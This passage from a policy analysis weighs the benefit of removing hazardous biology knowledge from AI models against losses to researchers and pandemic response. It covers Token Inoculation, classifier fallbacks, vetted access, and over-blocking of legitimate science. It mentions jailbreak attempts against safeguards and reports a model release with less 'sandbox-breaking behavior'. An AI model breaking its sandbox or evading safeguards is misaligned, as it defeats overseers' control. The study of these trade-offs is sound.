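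The tests measure hacking, so they are a poor guide to how much AI helps with fraud that relies on deceiving people. Models have improved considerably since late 2025, so the higher estimates may now be closer to the truth. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier paper on the method, predicts that direct studies of how much AI helps attackers will eventually replace some of this guesswork.

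As in biology, the results give the total effect of AI. Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything an AI model can do, either by bypassing a closed model's safeguards or by modifying an open-weight model. To estimate what removal from a single model would prevent, an analyst would again need to multiply by m, s and d. For attacks on known flaws, m is probably small, because Saebo and colleagues found that open-weight models already complete most such tasks.

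The calculation also has no separate term for the help AI gives defenders. Suppose AI makes attacks 20% more likely to succeed, while defenders' use of it makes them 10% less likely to succeed. The net effect is an 8% higher success rate, since 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. Removing the knowledge from every model either side uses would cut successful attacks by about 7%, compared with 17% if only attackers had been using AI. An analyst can subtract the lost help to defenders from the benefit of removal or count the resulting extra incidents as a loss, but doing both would count the same harm twice.

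## How are the loss and the risk reduction weighed against each other?

A developer deciding whether to remove hazardous knowledge from a model has three quantities to compare:

Net benefit = B − L − H

Removal does more good than harm on average if B − L − H is above zero, with all three terms in the same unit. B is the misuse harm that removal prevents in a year, and L is the annual loss to legitimate users. H is the extra harm from epidemics and attacks that happen anyway and meet a weaker defence. It is separate from L because ordinary losses are small and frequent, while a slightly worse response to one large epidemic could cause thousands of deaths.

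Nobody has estimated all three for any AI model, so some inputs below are invented. The calculations can show which inputs determine the answer, but not what a particular company should do.

### Break-even analysis

When one quantity is unknown, an analyst can work out how large it would have to be for costs and benefits to be equal, and then ask whether that size is plausible. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, used this method on American security budgets. It needs four things: the loss from a successful attack, the likelihood of one, the share of the risk that a measure removes, and the measure's cost. The likelihood is the hardest to know, so they solved for it:

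Attacks per year needed = yearly cost / (share of risk removed × loss per attack)

Mueller and Stewart estimated that domestic counterterrorism spending rose by $75 billion a year after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and assumed, generously, that the increase removed half the risk. They estimate that an attack like the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing costs about $500 million. The spending would be justified only if the country would face 300 such attacks a year without any security measures, or three attacks every four years on the scale of 2001, at $200 billion each. Mueller and Stewart find these numbers implausible. In the 12 years after 2001, they counted 54 cases in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States, killing 19 people in total. The FBI's $3 billion counterterrorism budget looks easier to justify. If it removes 90% of the risk, it breaks even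 if the country would otherwise face one attack on the scale of 2001 every 60 years.

The same method applies to knowledge removal. Suppose removal averts 1% of the roughly $100 billion a year that Righetti attributes to AI-assisted attacks, making it worth $1 billion a year. If the restriction slows down a million researchers whose time is worth $50 an hour, the break-even loss is $1 billion / (1 million × $50), or 20 hours per researcher per year. Removal is worthwhile only if they lose less than that. The table repeats the calculation for other shares and for two of the prices of a research hour discussed earlier. All the shares and the number of researchers are illustrative.

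| Share of the $100 billion averted | Benefit per year | Break-even loss per researcher at $50 an hour | At $100 (wage cost) | At $1,330 (average social return) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $100 million | 2 hours | 1 hour | 5 minutes |
| 1% | $1 billion | 20 hours | 10 hours | 45 minutes |
| 10% | $10 billion | 200 hours | 100 hours | 7.5 hours |

The number of researchers matters as much as the share. If only 10,000 use the model, the break-even loss in the 1% case at $50 an hour is 2,000 hours each. That is more than a full working year, so lost hours alone could not make removal a mistake.

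Break-even analysis helps most when people have some experience of the unknown quantity. Biologists, for example, can say whether losing 20 hours a year sounds right. It helps less when people have no such experience, as with very rare epidemics. An epidemic that kills 2.5 million people, Righetti's average, costs about $22 trillion at $8.75 million per death, so a restriction that costs $1 billion a year breaks even if it prevents one such epidemic every 22,000 years. People can have a view on whether an attack like the one in 2001 might happen every 60 years, but nobody has a useful intuition about an event hundreds of times rarer.

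The share of risk averted deserves as much scrutiny as the hours. Mueller and Stewart note that organisations usually adopt the most cost-effective security measures first. They cite a study of shopping centres in which reporting suspicious packages, the cheapest measure, cut the risk by 60%, while searching bags at the entrances cut it by 15%. A developer who already blocks dangerous requests and suspends suspicious accounts should likewise expect removing hazardous knowledge to reduce the risk by less than those earlier measures did.

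### Epidemics that would happen anyway

The third term, H, is the expected yearly harm from epidemics and attacks multiplied by the proportion by which weaker help makes that harm worse. The expected harm from attacks is fairly small. Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year from attackers without AI help, so a 1% worse response would cause about 20 more deaths a year. Natural epidemics are far more likely, and the weaker model would not help against those either.

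Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, estimated the average yearly toll of influenza pandemics. They fitted a curve to data on past pandemics and the output of insurers' models, which gave the yearly chance of a pandemic worse than any given severity. Adding up severity times probability along the curve gave about 720,000 expected deaths a year, and losses worth about $500 billion, or 0.6% of the world's income. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, simulated the next year 100,000 times, each with its own outbreaks, and averaged the deaths. They estimated 2.5 million deaths a year from respiratory diseases, with influenza accounting for 1.6 million and new coronaviruses for most of the rest.

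A response that was 1% worse would therefore lead to 7,200 more deaths a year on the first estimate and 25,000 more on the second. In the middle case worked out earlier, removing hazardous knowledge from one closed model prevented 168 deaths a year from misuse.

But 1% is a large effect for one model. It would be right if AI help would otherwise cut pandemic deaths by 5% and removal took away a fifth of that help, though both figures are invented. Barnsley and colleagues modelled earlier COVID-19 vaccination and found that each day gained would have prevented about 0.25% of deaths on average, so a 1% worse response is like a vaccine that arrives four days late.

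The next table gives all three terms in deaths per year. B is 168. L is the loss from the earlier example, in which 10,000 biologists lose a total of 250,000 hours. At $1,330 an hour, that is $332 million, equivalent to 38 deaths at $8.75 million each.

| Response worse by | Similar to a vaccine delay of | H, Fan and colleagues | Net benefit | H, Madhav and colleagues | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
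| 0.001% | 6 minutes | 7 | +123 | 25 | +105 |
| 0.01% | 1 hour | 72 | +58 | 250 | −120 |
| 0.1% | 10 hours | 720 | −590 | 2,500 | −2,370 |
| 1% | 4 days | 7,200 | −7,070 | 25,000 | −24,870 |

If lost research hours are the only loss counted, the benefit of removal is much larger than the loss in this example. Vaccine delay, the third term, can reverse that. Removal breaks even at an average delay of a little under two hours on the first estimate and about half an hour on the second. The average includes pandemics in which the restriction causes no delay, so a 1-in-100 chance of a one-day delay averages 14 minutes. At that probability the benefit still exceeds the loss on both estimates, but at 1 in 10 it no longer does on either.

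It is unclear which of those chances is closer to the truth. Substitutes and long trials may mean the vaccine arrives no later, but the response could get worse in other ways. Clinics may recognise the disease later, and health departments may misread early data. Anyone who argues for removal on the grounds of pandemic risk needs some reason to think all these effects together are very small.

REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024), a review by a University of Leeds group, argues that Madhav and colleagues have very probably overestimated average annual deaths from natural epidemics by a wide margin. Much of the historical data comes from before antibiotics, and the simulations include pandemics larger than any in modern records. The group notes that tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infection, kills 1.3 million people a year, about half the simulated average for pandemics. It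 also objects to counting deaths without accounting for the years of life lost.

The criticism about old data is reasonable, but a crude historical count still gives a large number of deaths. Fan and colleagues cite an estimate that a pandemic like that of 1918 would have killed 21 million to 33 million people under the conditions of 2015. Adding the World Health Organization's estimate of 14.8 million excess deaths in the first two years of COVID-19, and dividing by the 105 years from 1918 to 2022, gives 340,000 to 455,000 deaths a year. At that rate, a 0.1% worse response would mean 340 to 455 more deaths a year, still above the 168 in the example. The dispute over natural risk changes the break-even delay by a few hours, which matters less than not knowing how long the actual delay would be.

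### When a few catastrophes dominate the average

Respiratory epidemics killed fewer than 530 people in about 80% of the years that Madhav and colleagues simulated, and fewer than 80,000 in about 93%. But one year in 100 had at least 68 million deaths, and one in 1,000 had at least 220 million. The average was 2.5 million deaths a year, though almost no simulated year had a toll near that. Fan and colleagues found the same pattern, with severe pandemics accounting for about 95% of expected deaths.

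Annual deaths follow a heavy-tailed distribution, so the estimated loss depends strongly on whether it uses the median or the mean. A 1% worse response causes fewer than six extra deaths in the median year, but an average of 25,000 a year. The mean is the right figure for a decision that will apply over many years and countries, because most deaths occur in rare years. It is also harder to estimate, since a century of records may contain only one or two of the events that determine it.

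An analyst who uses the mean on one side of the comparison has to use it on the other. Righetti's figure of 12,000 extra deaths is the gap between two medians, and his ranges imply a mean nearer to 50,000. The 2.5 million of Madhav and colleagues is a mean, so comparing it with 12,000 understates the case for removal. If the middle case prevented the same 1.4% of 50,000 deaths, B would rise from 168 to 700. The break-even vaccine delay would then rise to about nine hours on the estimate of Fan and colleagues, and to between two and three hours on that of Madhav and colleagues.

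Many people would pay more to prevent one disaster that kills 10,000 than to prevent 10,000 separate deaths. The effect of this preference on the result depends on whether it applies to all catastrophes or only to terrorism. Suppose the estimate of Madhav and colleagues is right and removal makes the response 0.01% worse, so that the net benefit is −120. If deaths in any catastrophe count double, B rises to 336 and H to 500, and the net benefit falls to −202. If only deaths from terrorism count double, H stays at 250 (it includes too few deaths from attacks to matter here) and the net benefit becomes +48. A particular aversion to deliberate killing therefore favours removal, but a general aversion to mass death does not, because most mass death has natural causes.

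The second view has some official support. Mueller and Stewart cite a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that suggested valuing a death from terrorism at twice the usual amount. They prefer to use the ordinary value and add indirect costs, such as lost trade and cancelled travel, case by case. They also argue that officials who spend public money should be roughly neutral about risk, because the same money might save more lives elsewhere. In an earlier article, *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), they accuse officials of concentrating on worst cases and neglecting how unlikely these are.

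Their argument is weaker for biology than for bombs. Analysts could use past experience to bound the losses from the attacks in the data, but an engineered virus might spread further than any natural one. Someone who gives significant weight to a disaster from which civilisation would not recover may reasonably favour removal even when the expected deaths are the same either way. That person should say how likely the disaster is and how much this one model adds to the risk, because the decision then depends on those judgements.

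Certainty also affects how people see the two sides. Each researcher would barely notice the nearly certain loss of 20 hours a year, but an epidemic, though very unlikely, would be unforgettable. A company will hear far more about the epidemic than about the lost hours, regardless of which has the larger expected total.

### Who pays and who is protected

An engineered epidemic could reach anyone, so removal protects people everywhere, but the loss is spread less evenly. Of the 720,000 expected deaths a year that Fan and colleagues estimate, 390,000 are in lower-middle-income countries and 28,000 in high-income ones. If weaker help from AI models worsens the response to an epidemic by the same proportion everywhere, over half of the extra deaths would be in lower-middle-income countries and about 4% in high-income ones.

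Comparing H and B in dollars can hide a net loss of lives. Fan and colleagues value lives lower in poorer countries, and their $500 billion estimate works out at about $700,000 per death, while Righetti uses $8.75 million. If an analyst took H from Fan and colleagues and B from Righetti, a 0.1% worse response would give an H of $500 million and a B of $1.5 billion, and removal would seem to have a net benefit of about $640 million. The same case has a net loss of 590 lives when counted in deaths.

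The developer pays for little of this. *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) discusses the equivalent problem in laboratories. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped through badly maintained drains at a research site in Pirbright, England. Prosecutors could not show that any particular party was negligent, so the government paid for the slaughter of livestock, farmers lost business, and shoppers paid more for food. Economic theory predicts that people will take too much risk when they do not bear its cost.

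One proposal is to charge for the risk in advance. A laboratory could buy liability insurance and include the premium in the cost of the grant, or a public body could estimate the expected harm and collect a payment. Insurance works badly for the worst disasters because no insurer could cover a pandemic, and insurance also needs someone who is clearly liable. The public body is the better option for deliberate misuse.

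Applied to AI models, such a charge would cover only one of two harms. Releasing hazardous knowledge puts the public at risk, and removing it leaves patients with worse care. A developer that had to pay only for the first would have a reason to remove far too much. Developers may already have a weaker incentive to do so, because a terrorist attack traced to a chatbot would ruin a company's reputation and a late diagnosis would not. But customers who get worse answers may leave, which gives developers a reason to remove less. Which pressure is stronger probably varies by field, and clinical virology has few customers.

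### Counting each loss once

A valuation can count the same lost hour more than once. Suppose a vaccine team loses 100 hours because its model no longer has knowledge of a virus. An analyst might count the hours in L at the average social return, count the resulting vaccine delay in L again as patient deaths, and count the delay a third time in H as a worse pandemic response.

The loss depends on how the team responds to the lost time. If it works 100 extra hours and finishes the vaccine on schedule, the loss is those hours. If it doesn't, the loss is the harm from the vaccine being late. Suppose a fifth of the 250,000 lost hours in the example are spent on epidemic research whose results already count towards H. Those 50,000 hours should come out of L, which reduces it from $332 million to $266 million.

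The table gives one way to assign the overlapping items.

| Consequence | Where to count it | Where not to count it again |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst or scientist works longer and finishes on time | L, at the wage cost | H |
| A research project finishes late | L, at the social return or at the value of that result | L at the other of those two prices |
| A patient with an ordinary illness gets a late diagnosis | L, in healthy years | Any estimate of what the doctor's hour was worth to patients |
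| An outbreak or pandemic response is slower | H | L, as lost hours or as deaths in a delayed outbreak |
| Defenders stop fewer deliberate attacks | H | B, if the misuse estimate already allows for weaker defenders |

An analyst can omit outbreaks as easily as count them twice. Outbreaks that never become pandemics kill too few people to affect the estimates above, so an analyst who moves every outbreak from L to H and then takes H from Madhav and colleagues will leave out these smaller ones.

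### The gain-of-function assessment

The United States government has already tried to weigh the benefits of dual-use biology against its risks. In October 2014 it paused funding for gain-of-function research, in this case experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more harmful or contagious in mammals. The pause was to last until officials worked out a new policy. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, an agency head could exempt work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. The National Institutes of Health hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits.

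Casagrande (2016), in *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, presented the results of the eight-month study to the government's advisers. The firm that did the study calculated the risk of accidents by multiplying the chance of an infection outside the laboratory, the chance that the resulting outbreak escaped local control, and the harm if it did. It had too little data to estimate how often theft and sabotage would occur, so it used what amounts to a break-even analysis. It found that such acts would be as dangerous as accidents if someone covertly infected the public just once every 50 to 200 years. Since thefts and similar incidents had happened before, the firm advised giving security as much attention as safety.

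The advisers had asked in their framework how probable each benefit was, but Gryphon Scientific called its benefit assessment "largely qualitative". Its staff collected every argument for and against the research, contacted the people who had made them, and interviewed scientists who develop vaccines and drugs. They then sorted the benefits by whether another method could achieve them. They judged some experiments uniquely important, including work that allows manufacturers to produce enough influenza vaccine, and concluded that others had workable alternatives.

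That sorting is worth copying because it addresses the same question as k in the annual loss formula, and an analyst can often answer that question without being able to estimate a number. A virologist who cannot put a dollar value on a model's help can usually say whether a textbook, a colleague or another model would do instead.

The firm was less successful at the final comparison. In a second presentation, Casagrande reported that it lacked data on how often people make mistakes in biology laboratories, so it could not calculate absolute risk rigorously. It estimated relative risk instead, because dividing one risk by another cancels out much of the uncertainty. In one example, a modified virus was two to three times as likely to escape control and would kill ten times as many people, which made it 20 to 30 times as dangerous as the original. Casagrande conceded that such a ratio shows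 whether a laboratory needs more precautions, but not whether the research is worth doing. A thirtyfold increase in a negligible risk may be acceptable. Officials also had not agreed on an acceptable level of risk, and he thought that much of the dispute over the research came from this.

Developers of AI models often report relative results, such as how much better novices do with a model's help. A filter that halves that improvement may prevent thousands of deaths or almost none.

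Gryphon counted information as a risk only if it would help an attacker and nobody had published it yet. By that rule, removing published virology from a model would not reduce risk. The rule is too strict for AI, because a model can find, combine and explain published methods for someone who could not have used the papers alone. But the rule is a fair objection to attributing all of a method's danger to one model that knows it.

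Farquhar and colleagues call weighing the risks of research against its benefits an "apples-to-oranges" comparison. They think the benefits are harder to estimate, because an analyst can list the steps that lead to an accident but nobody knows what an experiment will find. For example, critics complained that scientists who reconstructed the genome of the 1918 influenza virus had promised only vague benefits, but the work may later have helped in managing the 2009 pandemic. Farquhar and colleagues propose putting a price only on the risk, adding it to the cost of the project, and letting expert reviewers decide whether the science is worth the total.

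A developer could borrow that idea by publishing its estimate of B in deaths or dollars and asking clinicians, virologists and security teams whether they would give up the model's help in exchange. This would work better for knowledge removal than for new experiments, because they already know what they use a model for. But they would be poor judges of H, because few of them have worked through a pandemic both with and without the model.

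### Losses that nobody sees

Drug regulators face a similar imbalance. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide, which many pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in countries that had approved it. The American regulator had withheld approval and was widely praised. Delaying a good drug also causes harm, but the patients who die in the meantime rarely know that the drug would have saved them.

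An example with invented numbers shows how many hidden deaths caution can cause. Suppose a new drug would prevent 5,000 deaths a year, but there is a 1-in-20 chance that it is dangerous and would kill 10,000 people before its withdrawal. One more year of testing would reveal for certain whether it is dangerous. That year would prevent 500 expected deaths (10,000 × 1/20) but cause 4,750 (5,000 × 19/20) by delaying a safe drug. Waiting would therefore cause more than nine times as many expected deaths as it prevented, and the two would be equal only if the chance of danger were one in three. Yet the only identifiable victims a regulator could face are the 10,000 who would die if the drug were approved and proved dangerous.

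Economists estimate the deaths caused by slow drug approval by comparing countries or periods with faster and slower approval. They then weigh the years of life gained from earlier access against those lost to drugs that regulators later withdrew. Similar comparisons are possible for AI models because developers change their restrictions on known dates. When Anthropic loosened its biology filters in August 2026, a hospital network that used the model could have compared its diagnoses before and after. To study knowledge removal, a network could move its clinics to a filtered model at different times and compare the clinics' diagnoses.

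A budget can miss large costs. Mueller and Stewart's $75 billion spending figure leaves out nearly $50 billion a year in costs that appeared in no agency's accounts, such as the time passengers spend in airport security queues.

The comparison with drugs is limited in three ways. A drug regulator has trial results for the product it is judging, but nobody has run a trial of a filtered model, so the loss from removal is less certain. A patient usually cannot get an unapproved drug, but a doctor can often open another chatbot, which makes the loss smaller. A delayed drug eventually arrives, but removed knowledge stays missing until the developer or someone else supplies it, so the loss lasts longer.

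### The case against putting numbers on it

The net benefits in the table range from +123 to −24,870 deaths a year, depending on an input that nobody has measured. A critic could reasonably object that a developer can use the table to justify whatever it had already decided by picking the row it likes. Righetti notes that experts using similar models have reached very different conclusions about nuclear terrorism and about laboratory accidents. Mueller and Stewart report that in 2010 a committee of the US National Research Council praised the government's methods for natural hazards but found none for terrorism that were adequate for making decisions. The estimate of H may therefore be more reliable than that of B, and the difference between them is no more reliable than the weaker estimate.

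Honestly made estimates can also mislead. Madhav and colleagues did not report a confidence interval for their average because it would have been narrow and suggested far more precision than they had. As an estimate is repeated from one document to the next, readers forget its caveats. Attackers, unlike viruses, also respond to safeguards, so a probability that was right before a developer acted may be wrong afterwards.

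Farquhar and colleagues answer that it is better to state even very uncertain numbers than to leave them implicit, because people can then see where they disagree, and because people judge small probabilities poorly. They add that insurers already price the risk of terrorism and cyber attacks. The insurance comparison is weaker than it seems, because an insurer only needs to be right on average across many policies and can cap its payouts, whereas a developer makes one decision about one model and cannot cap the harm.

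The first point is stronger. A developer who says that removal is obviously right must think it would delay the response to a pandemic by no more than a few hours on average, unless B is far larger than the middle case. One who says that it is obviously wrong must think that the delay would be longer, or that removal would barely hinder attackers. Both are testable claims. Outbreak specialists could run exercises on a simulated epidemic, giving half of the teams the full model and half the filtered one, and record how many hours later the second group reached each decision. This would not measure deaths, but the break-even delay is short enough that a difference of half a day would be informative.

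Many specialists Righetti cites recommend something between a full calculation and no calculation, with simple models, a representative range of expert opinion, and a written account of whatever the numbers leave out. That seems right here, but the written account should also give the rough size of each omitted effect wherever possible, even if it is only "more than ten deaths and fewer than a thousand".

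## Which restrictions lose the least defensive value?

A developer that leaves hazardous knowledge in a model usually relies on refusals, a fallback or vetted access for protection. The benefit of removal is therefore the protection it adds to those measures, and the loss includes the defensive help they would have preserved.

The middle case for misuse can illustrate this, using numbers that are all invented except Righetti's. Free use of one closed model would cause 1,200 extra deaths a year, 10% of Righetti's 12,000. The developer's classifier would prevent 80% of those deaths, and removal alone would prevent 70%. Any restriction would take 25 hours a year from each of 10,000 biologists. Vetted access would restore full help to half of them but let a few dishonest applicants cause ten more deaths.

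| Restriction | Deaths prevented a year | Hours biologists lose a year |
|---|---|---|
| Removal alone | 840 | 250,000 |
| Classifier with fallback | 960 | 250,000 |
| Classifier with fallback, plus vetted access for half | 950 | 125,000 |
| Removal and classifier with fallback | 1,128 | 250,000 |

Removal prevents 840 deaths compared with an unprotected model, but only 178 compared with the third row. It also means losing 125,000 research hours, because the vetted biologists can't use the model's help either. At the average social return on research, those hours would prevent about 19 deaths. Removal would still prevent a net 159 deaths, unless it weakened the response to epidemics enough to cause more deaths than that. If attackers got past the classifier half the time, removal alone would beat the fallback, so the ranking depends on how well the classifier works.

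### Narrower filtering

A narrower filter lowers q, the number of affected tasks, because fewer tasks need the removed knowledge. Developers can narrow a filter by filtering tokens instead of whole documents, as Rathi and Radford did. The remaining risk comes from knowledge that the narrower filter leaves in, such as general methods for growing viruses. Narrowing the filter doesn't help users whose work still falls inside the filtered area.

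Filters are also slow to correct. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, point out that a developer who changes its definition of hazardous text has to train the model again. By contrast, Anthropic rewrote the rules for its biology classifier, took advice from outside experts and retrained the classifier over several weeks. The first definition is likely to be wrong somewhere, so being able to change it easily is very valuable.

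### Marking knowledge instead of erasing it

Lee, Han and Yun at NAVER propose Token Inoculation, in which the model keeps the hazardous knowledge but does not use it in ordinary service. They scored each sentence in a collection of biology documents by whether its wording was closer to text about manipulating organisms or to text about clinical care. They put a marker before the roughly 40% of sentences that scored as most hazardous and continued training the model on the marked documents. They then trained it on 2,000 questions in which the marker came just before the hazardous answer, and on 500 of the same questions with no marker, followed by a refusal. Public users only receive answers generated without the marker, so the model refuses their hazardous questions.

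In the main test, on a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. (Refusals count as wrong, so the score can fall below the 25% expected from guessing.) The average score on biology, virology and subjects outside science and technology fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Ordinary refusal training cut WMDP-Bio accuracy further, to 1.9%, but it also cut the average on the other subjects to 47.9%. The best unlearning method came close, with 22.9% on WMDP-Bio and 72.7% on the other subjects.

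The results were worse on some other models. In Lee and colleagues' test on Llama 3.1-8B, accuracy on hazardous questions ended at 30.2%, and average accuracy on the other subjects fell from 71.9% to 56.2%. A developer therefore could not assume that its own model would lose as little as the one in the main test.

A version of the test without answer options gives the most useful result for valuation. The percentages Lee and colleagues report for 166 virology questions imply the following counts.

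| Model | Correct | Refused | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57 | 0 | 109 |
| Token Inoculation | 49 | 50 | 67 |
| Best unlearning method | 41 | 0 | 125 |
| Ordinary refusal training | 36 | 80 | 50 |

Token Inoculation refused 50 questions but gave only eight fewer correct answers than the original model, which would probably have got most of the refused questions wrong. Unlearning produced more wrong answers than the original, without warning the user. A virologist would lose time with the Token Inoculation model and might make mistakes with the unlearned one. Wrong answers can also help attackers. On 142 questions whose correct answers would be useful to an attacker, the unlearned model still gave usable detail 38.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Token Inoculation. The team ran this test only once for each method.

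Marking lowers q compared with blunt refusal training, because the model turns down fewer harmless requests. This seems to be because the model keeps the knowledge it needs to recognize hazardous ones. When Lee, Han and Yun varied how many of the hazardous training answers were correct, the models that kept more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing only hazardous questions, though the correlation over 24 runs was moderate (0.54). Rathi and Radford's filtered models learned to decline health questions more reliably than the unfiltered one, which seems to contradict this, but the filtered models did badly at telling one medical subject from another. Separating dangerous virology from ordinary virology probably takes some knowledge of both.

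The remaining risk is large if anyone obtains the model itself, because it still contains all the hazardous knowledge. Lee and colleagues exclude that case and say an openly released model would need other defences as well. They also acknowledge that their hazard score relies on keywords, that changing what counts as hazardous means marking the data and training again, and that they added the markers to finished models instead of using them from the start of training. Typing the marker into a question doesn't unlock the answers, and in their test it made refusal slightly more likely. A provider could perhaps have its own servers add the marker for a verified virologist, but a benchmark score is poor evidence of how much help she would get.

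### Fallback and the Fable 5 case

A fallback model lowers g, the gap per task. The largest public example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. Its classifiers sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic said it no longer trusted a narrow block on weapons questions, partly because well-resourced attackers might seek help with risky research and partly because the new model could do more real scientific work. In one test, Fable 5 was better than specialised protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's shell. That skill is useful for gene therapy but could also help someone design a dangerous virus.

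Fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions, but that average includes programmers and lawyers as well as biologists. According to Anthropic, its own scientists preferred the unrestricted model's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. Anthropic was testing its own product, but it did compare the model biologists wanted with the kind they were rerouted to. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over the rerouting.

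Anthropic said in August that the alternative had been to hold the model back for "weeks or months". A delay would have been no better for biologists, since Opus would have answered their questions either way. The launch left them worse off only compared with a narrower block, and Anthropic had not yet built a classifier that could apply one safely.

Anthropic then narrowed the block in stages. The August update removed about 85% of biology fallbacks, but professional research requests still fell back, by then to the newer Opus 5. With Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic let users search for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them, and reported about 60% fewer interventions by its cyber safeguards. In November, Fable 5.2 cut biology blocks by another 40% and cyber blocks by another 60%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and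 less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

If the mix of requests stayed the same, biology blocks are now about 9% of their level at launch and cyber blocks about 16%. Help Net Security reports that the company says its safeguards are as robust as before. If so, much of the early loss came from the classifier's imprecision, which added little safety. The changes did little for professional biologists, because Fable 5.2 still blocks most biology research.

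On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, its less restricted version, scored 60.9%. The five-point gap remained even though Anthropic had Opus 4.8 finish the tasks that the cyber safeguards interrupted.

The loss can spread beyond the flagged request. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that the weaker model keeps answering for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back, and that a file or search result can trigger the block as easily as a question. Companies that build their own tools on Fable have to set up the fallback themselves, and without it the request stops. Counting only flagged requests would therefore make q too low, and assuming that every user has a fallback would make g too low.

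A fallback still leaves the risk that someone gets past the classifier. At launch, outsiders spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that would defeat the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But Anthropic disclosed that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing, and said it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely.

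### Vetted access

Vetted access lowers N, the number of users who bear the loss. Anthropic began its biology programme with a few participants chosen in partnership with the US government. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that biomedical research organisations could apply for Mythos by November.

The security programme is further along. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) describes three tiers. Defense Access covers incident investigation and malware analysis, Red Team Access adds authorised simulated attacks, and Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids. Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 in 50 trials of multistage cyber operations under the safeguards for different users. For unverified users, the safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. The model completed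 four trials with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the Red Team Access result is effectively the same as with no safeguards.

Those trials resemble attacks, so four out of 50 is a poor measure of what an incident responder loses. The earlier scheme that the programme absorbed gives better evidence of the value of access. Between April and July 2026, its members used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their systems, according to Help Net Security. Members would have found some of these anyway. On a test with 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and an unrestricted Opus 5.5 found 81.3%, a difference of about 150 vulnerabilities.

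The remaining risk is that a verified user, or someone who steals a verified account, misuses the model. Anthropic reduces this risk by monitoring participants, which requires them to accept data retention or an approved alternative.

### What the company's choices imply

Anthropic keeps professional biology blocked for unverified users, as though opening it to everyone would do more harm than the block does. In the example, the lost hours are worth 38 deaths a year, and lifting the classifier would allow 960. Someone who thought Righetti's estimate was 20 times too high would still keep the block if lost hours were the only harm from it. Very different beliefs about misuse could therefore lead to the same choice, so the choice is weak evidence of which one Anthropic holds. When it explained the block, Anthropic put no probability on the catastrophe it feared.

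A better classifier reduces the loss to legitimate users even if the company weighs that loss against misuse as it did before, so the August update does not show that the company had changed its mind about the risk.

A company also weighs these things differently from society. Launching in June rather than months later brought in revenue from every other kind of customer, and biologists supplied only a small part of the revenue. Patients who might have benefited from faster research were not customers. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters report, adds that the company has its own laboratory and was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. The company had also said it would do early-stage drug research, though a spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

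Anthropic's scientists can use the unrestricted model, but most outside biologists cannot. The company therefore loses less than the field does, and could even benefit from a rival's delay. There is no evidence that this conflict of interest influenced the safeguards, and Anthropic has consistently said that it wants to widen access. But the conflict is a good reason for someone outside the company to estimate the loss.

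### What the safeguards cost

Removal costs little to run because the developer filters the data once, whereas a classifier has to check every request. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the cost of classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. At 5%, a developer that spends $10 billion a year running a model would spend $500 million on classifiers. If a third of that pays for the biology safeguards, they cost about $167 million a year, half of the $332 million that the 10,000 biologists lose in the example. Removal saves this money only if it lets the developer switch off the biology classifier, but in that case leaving out the saving would bias the comparison against removal.

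Anthropic says it charges for biology requests that it blocks before the model has answered, to discourage organised attempts to beat the safeguards. It doesn't charge when it blocks cyber requests at that stage, because wrong blocks are more common for cyber requests.

Checking identities costs less. If 10,000 applications each took four hours to check at $100 an hour, the work would cost $4 million. The wait may matter more than the money. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic aims to answer Defense Access applications within a few days and that Red Team Access reviews may take a few weeks. A hospital that applies only after an intrusion would probably still be waiting during the most important days.

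The greatest loss probably comes from excluding people without an institution. Individual researchers cannot get Red Team Access, and they need a record of reporting vulnerabilities to get Defense Access. Mythos for biology is for organisations. Even Anthropic's free and discounted subscriptions for scientists require a principal investigator at an academic or non-profit institution.

The users whom vetting excludes often have the fewest substitutes for the model. Suppose vetting covers 60% of biologists, who could otherwise recover 60% of their lost time by other means. The remaining 40% can recover only 35% of theirs. Vetting then eliminates about 48% of the total loss that remains after substitution, not 60%. A developer can reach some of the excluded users by offering a product instead of direct access to the model. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic's enterprise customers can use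 Mythos 5.2 through a tool that scans their code for vulnerabilities, even if they have not joined the verification programme.

### Models that cannot use vetted access

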